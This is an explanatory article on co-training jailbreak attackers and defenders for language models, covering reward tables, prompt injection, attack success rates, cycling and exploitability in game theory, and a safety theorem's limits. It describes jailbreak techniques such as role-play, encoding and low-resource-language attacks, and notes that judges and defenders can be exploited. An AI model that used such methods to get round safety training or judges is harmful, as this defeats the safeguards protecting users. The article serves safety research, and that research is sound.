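# Convergence, cycling and forgetting when jailbreak attackers and defenders are trained together

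## What does it mean to train a jailbreak attacker and a defender together?

Attacker–defender co-training is a method of safety training for large language models. One model, the attacker, learns to write prompts that get forbidden answers from a second model, the defender. The defender learns to withhold those answers while still helping with ordinary requests. Each model's training data comes from the other, so the data changes as the models do. Groups at several universities and at OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta published versions of the method in 2025 and 2026. Researchers still disagree about whether a defender trained this way becomes hard to attack in general or only learns to resist the attacker it trained against.

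The method builds on ordinary refusal training. Before releasing a chat model, developers train it until it reliably declines harmful requests, either by showing it such requests paired with the responses they want or by letting it answer and rewarding the acceptable answers. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around that training. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, distinguish the seed prompt, which states the harmful request plainly, from the attack prompt, which disguises the same request, for instance inside a role-play or an encoding. They applied eleven known jailbreaks to eight models with downloadable weights, and the share of unsafe responses rose from about 11% to about 19%. It rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smallest models but fell slightly for three of the larger ones.

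Training a model to refuse a fixed set of collected attack prompts works against those prompts for a while. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, says fixed sets lose their value as tests because developers patch well-known prompts, test data leaks into training data, and attackers invent new methods. Fixed sets are also small, which is a weakness in training data. According to Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in such sets and stay vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with a related kind of attack. Defences that let through few fixed attacks let through up to 50% of attacks optimised against them. But the figure for optimised attacks comes from 40 cases chosen because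 they were vulnerable, so some of the difference reflects harder cases rather than better attacks.

Co-training replaces the fixed set with a model that keeps writing new attacks.

### One round of training

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a good example because its rewards are simple. Each round begins with a seed prompt drawn from a set of 26,000, half harmful and half harmless. A harmful seed might ask for a program that deletes government files, while its harmless counterpart asks for one that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites the seed, trying to make a harmful request stealthier without changing its aim, or to make a harmless request look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The defender sees only the rewrite and answers it. A safety classifier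 called WildGuard then acts as the judge, labeling whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

The labels turn into rewards through two components, one for the harmfulness of the answer and one for whether the defender refused when it should have. If each component is worth one point, a round can end in these ways:

| Attacker's prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
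|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless, but no refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The attacker can therefore gain either by getting the defender to give a harmful answer or by getting it to refuse a harmless request, which raises the attacker's reward from −2 to 0. Liu and colleagues add a point for rewrites that keep the intent of the seed, since the attacker could otherwise drift away from the request it was supposed to disguise. Both roles also earn a point for following the required output format.

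*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that zero-sum rewards, where one side's gain equals the other's loss, have a flaw. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win too easily by making the defender produce gibberish. In the paper's system, AdvGame, the attacker gains only when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The two sides still compete, but their rewards are no longer zero-sum.

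Reinforcement learning then uses the rewards to update the models, without anyone having to supply correct outputs in advance. A model produces several outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring outputs more probable.

Several of the systems discussed here use a variant called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each output against others written for the same task. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the attacker writes sixteen attacks for each harmful goal, and each attack gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. GRPO turns each reward into a weight by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all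 sixteen fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. A further penalty for departing from the original model helps keep the text readable.

Once the weights have changed, the next round starts with a slightly different attacker facing a slightly different defender.

The harmless seeds keep the defender from winning by refusing everything. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that refusing everything is optimal when the reward covers safety alone, although it makes the defender useless to anyone with an honest question. Something close to this happens in practice, even outside co-training. When Liu and colleagues tested another safety method, LLM-LAT, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, harmful answers nearly vanished, but compliance with harmless requests that merely look dangerous also fell, from 92.4% to 0.4%. Researchers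 call this over-refusal, and they usually guard against it by mixing harmless requests into the defender's training. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, as Liu and colleagues do, while Tava allows at most 32 harmless examples for every 64 drawn from successful attacks.

### Shared weights, separate models and adapters

In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both parts, with different instructions for each. This is self-play in the strict sense, and it saves memory, but every update for one role also changes the other. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) analyze the effects in *The Attacker in the Mirror*. When the defender resists an attack, the combined update makes the safe answer more probable and, because the attack failed, makes the attack prompt less probable. The model moves away from prompts it can already handle without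 necessarily finding harder ones. When the attack succeeds, one part of the update reinforces the prompt while another trains the model to resist it, and both parts change the same weights.

Using two separate models avoids the conflict but requires storing and training both. Wen and colleagues, Paulus and colleagues, and Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, all use separate models. The two models can differ in size and family. Tava, for example, pairs a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker with a much smaller Phi defender.

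*The Attacker in the Mirror* proposes a compromise: freeze one base model and train a separate low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each role. Each adapter is a set of extra weights that modifies the frozen model's behaviour, and is about 1% to 3% of the base model's size in parameters. This produced stronger attackers. Against the same untrained base model, they succeeded on 35% of goals at 3 billion parameters and 24% at 7 billion, compared with 18% and 9% for shared-weight attackers. The defenders benefited less consistently. At 3 billion parameters, the adapter version resisted attacks better on every test, but at 14 billion, attacks succeeded less often against the shared-weight model on most tests. The two roles do conflict mathematically, but how much this harms the defender seems to depend on the size of the model.

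Systems also differ in when each side learns. Liu et al. and Paulus et al. update both sides at once, from the same batch of exchanges. Wen et al. alternate: they freeze the attacker while the defender trains for a set number of steps, then swap. Tava runs two attacker updates and then one defender update, but skips the defender's turn if the attacker has produced fewer than four usable successes. Alternating gives each side a fixed opponent to train against. Paulus et al. consider it inefficient and potentially unstable, because each side spends its turn fitting an opponent that is about to change. The published systems also use different rewards and algorithms, so we can't tell from their headline scores which schedule is better.

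### Prompt injection

Some of the largest-scale evidence on co-training concerns prompt injection, an attack related to jailbreaking. The attacker places instructions where a model will read them and tries to make the model follow them over the instructions it ought to follow. These can be in a user's message meant to override the developer's rules (direct injection) or in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page, email or file (indirect injection). In a jailbreak, the attacker wants content the model should never produce for anyone, whereas in an injection the attacker may want an action that would be harmless if the right person had requested it.

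The training loop is nearly the same. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI let their attacker alter one tool result or a small set of files during a defender's task, with a goal such as leaking simulated private data. The attacker is rewarded if it achieves the goal within the rules. The defender is rewarded for resisting and also for finishing the original task, which serves the same purpose as the harmless seeds in Self-RedTeam. OpenAI trained jailbreaks in the same framework, and used about as much computing power for the whole run as for some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. The company calls the method self-play, though the attacker faces a population of different defender models and does not share its weights with them.

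A program can often check whether an injection worked, for example by searching the output for a secret PIN, but another model usually judges whether a jailbreak worked. This difference matters when reading the results.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure in this field is the attack success rate (ASR), which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful goals achieved at least once within a set number of attempts. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread across 25 goals. The ASR is 4% by attempt and 25% by goal. Tava reports success on the first attempt and success within eight attempts separately, as ASR@1 and ASR@8.

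The number of attempts can matter more than the quality of the attack. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. But real goals differ in difficulty. If attempts succeed 2% of the time on half the goals and never on the other half, the average per attempt is still 1%, but the attacker achieves only about 42% of the goals within 90 attempts. The success rate over many attempts therefore has to be measured directly, because it cannot be calculated from the single-attempt rate.

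An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows which judge was used, as well as how many attempts were allowed. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and scored the same attack in different ways. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted 96% of cases as successes, while a language model that assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. They also read 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published claims about which system is safer rely on comparing success rates that do not measure the same thing.

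### Possible outcomes and a definition of robustness

Training an attacker and a defender together can turn out in several ways. Ideally, old attacks keep failing and new ones become harder to find. The two sides may instead cycle. For example, a defender learns to refuse requests wrapped in role-play, so the attacker switches to encoded requests. Learning to refuse these weakens the defender's resistance to role-play, and the attacker switches back. The defender can also forget without this cycling. If the attacker abandons a type of attack, the defender gets no more practice against it and may lose its resistance, and nobody notices until someone outside the training run tries that attack again. Finally, the attacker can stall, either because it settles on a few similar prompts or because it fails so uniformly that its rewards give no signal for how to improve. The defender then stops learning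 from it, whether or not other weaknesses remain.

Here, a defender has real robustness if capable attackers from outside its training loop rarely succeed against it within a stated attack budget, and if it does not refuse too many harmless requests (over-refusal). Outside attackers include established attack methods not used in training, human testers, and new models trained specifically against the finished defender. They must be capable because almost any defender resists a weak attack. The budget covers the number of attempts and what the attacker can see between them, such as the defender's earlier answers. Over-refusal needs a separate test, preferably on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model can answer everyday questions well and still refuse legitimate requests from a novelist or a nurse.

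## Why can the two sides keep chasing each other without settling?

A defender can improve in every round of co-training and still end up no harder to attack than it was at the start. This can happen when the best defence depends on the current attack and the best attack depends on the current defence. A game with made-up numbers, small enough to solve by hand, shows how.

Suppose the attacker can use two kinds of attack, role-play and encoding, and the defender can guard against only one of them at a time. An attack succeeds 10% of the time if the defender is guarding against it and 60% of the time if not.

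| | Role-play guard | Encoding guard |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play attack | 10% | 60% |
| Encoding attack | 60% | 10% |

If training begins with role-play attacks against the encoding guard, the attack success rate is 60%. The defender retrains and adopts the role-play guard, which lowers the rate to 10%. The attacker then discovers encoding, which raises it back to 60%. The defender switches to the encoding guard (10%), the attacker returns to role-play (60%), and both are back where they began, even though each move was the best response to the other side's current strategy.

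On a test with equal numbers of attacks from both families, the attack success rate would be 35% both before and after each retraining. Each retraining still looks like an improvement to the people training the defender, because the success rate they see falls by 50 points.

The two sides can settle only if each mixes its choices, because the other could exploit any single choice. Suppose the defender uses the role-play guard for a randomly chosen share *q* of requests and the encoding guard for the rest. Role-play attacks then succeed 60 − 50*q* percent of the time, and encoding attacks 10 + 50*q* percent. The attacker will use whichever works better, so the defender does best by making them equal, at *q* = ½, where both succeed 35% of the time. By the same reasoning, the attacker does best by splitting its attacks evenly between role-play and encoding. This pair of mixtures is the game's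 only Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone, and the 35% success rate is the value of the game.

Training against the latest opponent has trouble reaching this point. If 51% of attacks are role-play, the role-play guard does better than a coin flip between the two guards, and if 49% are, the encoding guard does better. At exactly 50%, both guards and every mixture of them do equally well, so the defender's reward doesn't push it towards mixing evenly.

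### A guard that covers both families

Play can settle if the defender has a third option, a broad guard that holds both families to 15%. The two narrow guards average 35% across the families, so mixing them in can only worsen the defender's worst case. Against the broad guard, the attacker gets 15% whatever it does, and the defender has no reason to switch as long as the attacker keeps using both families.

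The broad guard is the defender's best choice, though, only while role-play and encoding each make up at least a tenth of the attacks. If role-play makes up a share *p* of the attacks, the role-play guard lets through 60 − 50*p* percent, which falls below the broad guard's 15% once *p* is above 0.9. A defender that faces only role-play can cut the rate from 15% to 10% by switching to the role-play guard. The attacker can then switch to encoding and succeed 60% of the time, which restarts the cycle.

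The attacker has no incentive to keep using a mixture either. Both families give it the same payoff against the broad guard, so it loses nothing by drifting towards one of them. And if training starts with a single-family attacker and fully optimises the defender against it, the defender never picks the broad guard. It switches from one narrow guard to the other, as before, even though the broad guard would have ended the chase.

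Cycling continues only if something stops the defender from acquiring and keeping broad protection. If one defender could hold both role-play and encoded-text attacks to a 10% success rate, it would gain nothing by specialising. One possible reason is limited capacity, since a small model may not be able to learn both defences equally well. Another is over-refusal. A defender that refuses both fiction and encoded text more readily will refuse more legitimate requests from novelists and programmers, so one that currently faces only role-play attacks earns more reward by refusing less encoded text. The third is forgetting, which can cause cycling even when the model has room for both defences and they don't increase over-refusal.

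Similar patterns appear in network security. *Fixed Points in Cyber Space* (Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues, 2021) studied classifiers that detect traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. When the attacker looked for the smallest change that would fool the classifier, retraining it once could be enough to make most later attacks of the same kind fail, and the contest settled. But the researchers argue that real attackers can change their traffic almost at will, so this settled state would be unlikely to last. Someone writing jailbreaks has much the same freedom. The researchers also expect attackers to exploit forgetting, since a defender handling heavy traffic may be unable to store every old example and retrain on it. They hypothesize that the contest could plausibly end in "Whitelisting Hell", an extreme form of over-refusal in which the defender drops all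 traffic outside a few narrow, changing corridors.

### Small steps instead of full retraining

Reinforcement learning can fail to settle at the equilibrium even though it changes a model in small steps, whereas full retraining jumps past it. The two-guard game is an example. Let *x* be the share of role-play attacks minus one half, and let *y* be the defender's share of the encoding guard minus one half. The attack success rate is then 35 + 100*xy* percent. The attacker tries to raise *xy* and the defender tries to lower it, and the equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0.

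The slope of *xy* is *y* in the attacker's direction and *x* in the defender's. If both sides take a step of size *η* at the same time, the update is

*x*′ = *x* + *ηy*,  *y*′ = *y* − *ηx*.

Squaring and adding makes the cross terms cancel and leaves

*x*′² + *y*′² = (1 + *η*²)(*x*² + *y*²).

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + *η*²). With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 in 100 steps, while the two sides circle the equilibrium a little over one and a half times. If the attacker starts with a 70/30 mix and the defender with an even one, one side ends up with a single pure strategy after just under 200 steps. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but do not reverse it.

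If the sides take turns, the defender responds to the attacker's new position, so its update becomes *y*′ = *y* − *ηx*′. The quantity *x*² + *ηxy* + *y*² then stays constant, so the pair travels round a slightly squashed circle without spiralling outward or settling at the equilibrium. With steps of 0.1, its distance from equilibrium varies by only about 5%.

Paulus and colleagues consider alternating updates potentially unstable, but in this toy game alternating single steps is the more stable choice. Longer turns change the result, and Wen and colleagues, for example, train each side for a set number of steps before swapping. Twenty steps of 0.1 against a frozen opponent add up to one step of size 2, which is large enough to turn the closed loop into growing swings between extremes. Gradient training then behaves like the best-response cycle again. The game shows that "alternating" covers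 schedules with very different behaviour, but it can't show how long turns must be to cause these swings in a language model.

### Why the average can settle when the latest strategy does not

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that the same loop occurs in other games, across a large family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". Each player favours the strategies that would have earned most so far, while a penalty keeps it from switching entirely to the best one. The family includes a form of gradient learning and multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of each strategy exponentially with its payoff. Suppose a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every available strategy, as the two-guard game does. If both players learn by these rules in continuous time, almost every path of play returns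 arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often.

The proof relies on two facts. With infinitely small steps, *x*² + *y*² in the example stays constant. Mertikopoulos and colleagues construct a matching constant for the general case and use it to show that the players' scores, measured relative to one another, stay bounded. They also show that the dynamics preserve volume, so a cloud of starting points can stretch and bend but cannot shrink to a point. By Poincaré's 1890 recurrence theorem, a bounded system that preserves volume keeps returning close to where it started.

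Another theorem in the same paper shows that superfluous strategies die out in games like the one with the broad guard, where no equilibrium uses every strategy. The defender gradually drops the two narrow guards in favor of the broad one, the attacker keeps using both families, and the success rate settles at 15%. Full retraining never reached this outcome. These rules do because they add up payoffs over the whole history of play, so a family the attacker has recently abandoned still counts.

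Real algorithms take steps of finite size, which makes the problem worse when the equilibrium uses every strategy. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) showed in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that play under multiplicative weights then moves away from equilibrium and towards the boundary, where players drop some strategies altogether. This happens even with some step sizes that shrink over time. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that players' actual behaviour concentrates around deterministic choices. In the two-guard game, the defender would nearly always be committed to one guard and open to the other family almost 60% of the time.

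The average of the strategies over time does converge to equilibrium, though, which is why textbooks and papers often describe the same rules as converging. The argument uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned on average by always playing the single strategy that looks best in hindsight. A no-regret rule drives regret to zero or below, whatever the opponent does.

Suppose that after a long run both players' regret is at most *ε* percentage points and the average attack success rate has been *v*. Since the attacker's regret is at most *ε*, neither family on its own would have succeeded more than *v* + *ε* percent of the time against the guards the defender used. The bound on the defender's regret means that *v* is at most *ε* above the success rate the best single guard would have allowed, which in the two-guard game is no more than the game's value of 35%. A defender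 that picks at random among all its past guards, in the proportions it used them, therefore allows any attack to succeed at most 35 + 2*ε* percent of the time.

This argument holds even if both sides keep changing strategy. Over one full best-response cycle, each of the four pairings of attack and guard occurs once, so the average success rate is 35%. Any fixed guard or attack family would also have averaged 35%, so neither side has any regret. The average defender is exactly the equilibrium coin flip, even though each defender in the cycle let one attack family succeed 60% of the time. Mertikopoulos and colleagues make the general point that you can't tell from regret whether a system settles or cycles forever. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) goes further for games with two strategies on each side, proving that under plain gradient descent average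 regret vanishes while play diverges from equilibrium.

Developers normally release one checkpoint, often the last, and a guarantee about the average does not extend to it. If training in the example ends on the defender's turn, the released model stops 90% of the attacks it has just trained on and 40% of the others. Deploying the average would mean keeping many checkpoints and choosing one at random for each request, which would take considerable memory. Averaging the checkpoints' weights into a single model is not equivalent, because a neural network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights.

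Mathematicians have therefore looked for rules whose latest strategy converges, a property that *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) describes as highly desirable for applications. One such rule is the extra-gradient method. Each side predicts where both would be after an ordinary step, then steps from its current position in the direction that would be best at that predicted point. On *xy* with steps of 0.1, this turns the outward spiral into an inward one, and after 100 steps the distance from equilibrium is about 61% of its initial value.

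Optimistic multiplicative weights, a learning rule that tries to anticipate the opponent, eventually reaches equilibrium. However, *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reports a proof that its latest strategy can take arbitrarily long to do so in the worst case, although its average strategy converges quickly. These results concern games in which the payoff is linear in each side's mixture of strategies, so they may not carry over unchanged to two language models exchanging text.

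### The Red Queen

The idea of running hard without getting ahead comes from evolutionary biology. In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen published "A New Evolutionary Law", whose argument and reception Solé (2022) recounts in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*. Van Valen studied the fossil record and found that, within almost every group he examined, the members' chance of extinction seemed not to depend on how long they had existed. This was odd because, if evolution steadily made species better at surviving, modern mammals should die out less often than their distant ancestors did.

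Van Valen's explanation was that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are adapting too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who says that people in her country must run as fast as they can just to stay in place.

Van Valen's 1973 paper mentioned zero-sum games, and *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980) explained how they relate to evolution. Living things compete for a roughly constant supply of food energy, so any gain in one species' fitness equals the combined loss of all the species it interacts with. Van Valen allowed for exceptions, such as the first colonisation of a new habitat and the great mass extinctions. He also thought that evolution does not usually reduce to a two-player game, so attacker–defender training is a much simpler case than the one he had in mind.

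Biologists soon questioned the constant extinction rate, and some now think climate and geology matter more over long periods. According to Solé, the hypothesis has better support over short periods. For example, selection favors rare types in both the water flea *Daphnia magna* and a bacterium that infects it. The two-guard game is similar in that the more the defender relies on one guard, the better the other attack works.

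However, the name "Red Queen" can describe very different histories. Rabbits and foxes might both get faster for thousands of generations, so that foxes still catch the same share of rabbits even though a modern rabbit would easily outrun an ancient fox. Or a host and a parasite might rotate among a few types, so that a modern host has no general advantage over an ancient host. Either history can produce a constant rate of capture or infection. Similarly, an attack success rate that stays around the same level throughout co-training could reflect either pattern, which is one reason to test checkpoints from different stages of training against each other.

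Computer scientists took up the idea in competitive co-evolution, where two populations of candidate programs evolve and each program is scored against the other population. In experiments with evolving robots, the robots often ended up in loops, abandoning strategies and later rediscovering similar ones. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, reproduced the problem in three very simple games played with numbers. They traced it to intransitive superiority, where A beats B and B beats C, but C may still beat A. In such a game, a population can appear to improve at every step while passing through the same strategies again. They also distinguish how well a player does against its current opponents from how well it does on an external measure.

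In Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model evolved programs to beat a single opponent, and each program defeated only about 28% of a collection of human-written rivals. Raj and Deb's *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) proposes evolving jailbreaks and guardrails as two populations and scoring each candidate against the whole opposing population, so that it cannot win by overfitting to one rival. Raj and Deb have not yet tested this with language models, and they leave open whether the process would still converge with many independent groups of attackers and defenders.

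### Progress that accumulates and progress that cancels out

Few games are completely cyclic. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proved that a broad class of games splits into the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, every player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the result. Progress is cumulative because a player that beats the current champion also beats everyone the champion could beat. In a purely cyclic game, each player's wins and losses cancel out across the whole population, so nobody is better overall. Self-play works well when the transitive part dominates, because it relies on players that beat the latest version also beating the earlier ones. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) describes the same split for any table of pairwise results in which one player's advantage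 is the other's disadvantage.

The theorem applies to symmetric games like chess, in which both players choose from the same set of strategies. Attackers and defenders choose from different sets, but the game becomes symmetric if each player is a model that does both jobs. The two models attack each other, and each one's score is its success rate minus its opponent's. In the two-guard game, a model with leanings (*x*, *y*) scores 100(*xy*′ − *x*′*y*) against one with leanings (*x*′, *y*′). Apart from the factor of 100, this is the formula for the "disc game", which Balduzzi and colleagues use as their example of a purely cyclic game.

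Each model is named by its attack and then its guard, with R for role-play and E for encoding. The four models form a cycle in which RR beats RE, RE beats EE, EE beats ER, and ER beats RR, each time by 50 points.

Adding the broad guard also gives the game a cumulative part. We can see it by averaging each guard's attack success rate over the two families, then recording how far each family's rate is from that average.

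| Guard | Average | Role-play attacks | Encoding attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 35% | −25 points | +25 points |
| Encoding | 35% | +25 points | −25 points |
| Broad | 15% | 0 | 0 |

The cumulative part is in each guard's average across the attack families, where the broad guard is 20 points better than either narrow one. The cyclic part is in how far each guard departs from its average on a particular family. Against role-play, the role-play guard does 25 points better than its average. When the attacker uses only role-play, this outweighs the guard's 20-point overall disadvantage, so the defender gains 5 points by specialising. If the broad guard held both families to 8% instead, its average lead would be 27 points, specialising would no longer help, and the same training procedure would make lasting progress instead of cycling.

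The measured split depends on which opponents go into the average. If nineteen in twenty test attacks were role-play, the role-play guard would average 12.5% and look better than the broad one. Strategies that nobody has tried yet are a harder problem. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that someone who had seen only rock and paper would draw different conclusions from someone who had also seen scissors. To the first person, paper would look like the better move. Similarly, a defender may do better than all its predecessors against every known family of attack and still be one stage in a longer cycle.

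## If training did settle, what would that guarantee?

Reaching a Nash equilibrium does not by itself make a defender safe. In the two-guard game, the attacker still succeeds 35% of the time at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues, however, prove that at equilibrium the defender in an idealised version of Self-RedTeam answers every possible prompt in a way that the game's reward model rates as safe.

### The safety theorem

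In the idealised game, the attacker sends one prompt and the defender answers it once. A reward model gives the pair a score between −1 and 1. Unsafe answers score −1, safe answers score 0 or more, and a plain refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the two sides are at equilibrium, yet some prompt still gets an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time, giving the defender a score of −1. At equilibrium the attacker has nothing to gain by changing, so the defender's average must already be −1. But the defender could raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, so the two sides were not at equilibrium.

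The argument fails in the two-guard game because that defender cannot fall back on refusing everything. It also has to choose a guard before it sees the attack, so better protection against role-play means weaker protection against encoding. In the theorem, the defender picks the best answer to each prompt separately, without affecting its other answers. A real network can easily learn to refuse everything, but changing its answer to one prompt without affecting its answers to others is much harder.

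### Which prompts the attacker can send

The proof requires an attacker that can send any prompt, any number of times. Self-RedTeam's attacker has much less freedom. It rewrites seeds from a fixed collection, earns a point for keeping each seed's intent, and receives a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Half the seeds go to the defender unchanged, and training stops after 200 steps.

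If a defender fails on requests in a language that the attacker never uses, it gets no practice against them, and the two can settle with the weakness still there. The game also consists of a single exchange, so the theorem doesn't cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

Liu and colleagues deal with part of this problem in an appendix. They treat the extra rewards, for format and for keeping the seed's intent, as limits on the strategies each side may use, so the guarantee covers only attackers within those limits. They say the original proof carries over word for word, but it needs a small repair. The proof uses a defender that refuses everything, and the limits don't allow refusing harmless requests. A defender that refuses only harmful requests could replace it, if one exists within the limits.

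Training doesn't strictly enforce the limits either, since breaking them only reduces the reward. Liu and colleagues cite standard results from optimisation theory to argue that a large enough penalty keeps the resulting error bounded, but they don't calculate the bound for their own models.

### What the judge has to get right

In the theorem, "safe" means that the reward model gives a response a score of at least 0. If the reward model scores a harmful answer as harmless, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it. That answer can remain at equilibrium, and further training against the same reward model gives neither side an incentive to remove it.

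Liu and colleagues checked whether their results depended on WildGuard, the judge they used in training. They trained a second 7-billion-parameter defender with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard. When WildGuard evaluated both defenders, the second did better on 8 of 11 safety measures. The trained models also resisted outside attacks better than the originals according to two other judges, GPT-4o and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. So the improvement is probably not only a result of using one particular classifier. But the theorem applies only if the judge is right about every prompt and answer, which comparisons of average scores can't establish.

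### Exploitability and flat reward curves

The theorem describes what an equilibrium would be like, but Liu and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee training will reach one. They note that the defender's rate of harmless answers levels off near 100% during training, and they take this and better benchmark scores as a sign that training is moving towards the safe region.

A level curve of the defender's success rate doesn't show that the defender would withstand a different mix of attacks. Suppose the attacker in the two-guard game splits its attacks evenly between role-play and encoding. It succeeds 35% of the time whatever the defender does, so the defender could drift from an even mix of guards to the role-play guard alone without moving the curve. If the attacker then switched entirely to encoding, it would succeed 60% of the time. Even a curve near 100% could mean either that no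 attack works or that this attacker has stopped finding the ones that do.

The missing measurement is exploitability, which *ApproxED* (2023) describes as how much players can gain by changing only their own strategies. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it using the best response, the opposing strategy that does the most damage. Each player's shortfall is the gap between the value of the game and what the player gets against a best response. The sum of the two shortfalls is called NashConv, and half of it is the pair's exploitability, which is zero only at equilibrium.

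Suppose the defender in the two-guard game uses the role-play guard 70% of the time and the attacker uses role-play 60% of the time. The attack success rate is 33%, slightly better for the defender than the equilibrium rate of 35%. However:

- The attacker could switch entirely to encoding and succeed 45% of the time, which puts the defender's shortfall at 10 points.
- The defender could switch entirely to the role-play guard and cut the rate to 30%, which puts the attacker's shortfall at 5 points.

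NashConv is therefore 15 points, and exploitability is 7.5 points. Calculating NashConv doesn't require knowing the value of the game, since 45 minus 30 gives the same 15 points.

For safety, only the defender's shortfall matters. If a perfectly safe defender is possible, the value of the game is a success rate of zero, so the trained defender's shortfall is the best possible attacker's success rate against it. The training curve shows the success rate of one attacker, so it can only give a lower limit on that shortfall.

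Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game as large as chess, let alone one played in English. Timbers and colleagues approximate it by freezing one player and training an opponent against it, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem because the frozen player doesn't change. They tested this on Leduc poker, which is small enough to compute the best response exactly. A weak agent lost an average of 0.72 points a game to a strong opponent. A neural network trained to exploit the agent won about 2.2 points a game, averaged over the two seats, and the exact maximum was about 2.4. The ordinary match missed most of the agent's weakness, while the trained opponent found about 93% of it.

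An approximate best response can miss weaknesses, but any it finds are real, so finding none is weaker evidence than finding some. Exploitability also doesn't reflect how hard a weakness is to find, which matters for jailbreaks. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. Similarly, in the theorem's game, a defender that fails on one prompt has the same worst case as a defender that complies with everything. They suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs before it wins, which is similar to an attack budget.

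Some researchers train players to reduce exploitability directly. *ApproxED* learns an estimate of each player's best response and adjusts both strategies to reduce the estimated gain from switching to it. Its test games include rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, which are tiny compared with red-teaming. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) applies the idea to language models by building a population of attackers and searching for mixtures of them that reduce exploitability. This measure of exploitability leaves out any weakness that none of the attackers in the population can exploit.

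Self-RedTeam's finished defenders are not at the equilibrium in the theorem. PAIR, an outside attack in which a language model keeps refining a single message, still succeeded 11% to 19% of the time, depending on the defender's size. PAIR had several tries, but each success came from one prompt that the attacker in the game could also have sent. Unless the judge was wrong every time, the defenders still gave unsafe answers to some prompts.

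### An equilibrium that refuses everything

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that it guarantees too little, showing that a defender can satisfy it perfectly and still be useless.

Suppose the attacker sends only plainly malicious requests, for which no answer scores above 0. A defender that refuses everything scores 0 and can't do better against these requests. The attacker can't lower that score, because a refusal always scores 0. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the pair is at equilibrium.

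An ideal defender, which La Malfa and colleagues call an oracle, refuses malicious requests and gives the most helpful safe answer to all others. It also scores 0 against the same attacker, and sending a harmless request would only raise that score. This pair is also at equilibrium, as is a pair whose defender helps with cooking but refuses every question about chemistry. All these defenders earn the same score at equilibrium because the attacker never sends the requests they would answer differently.

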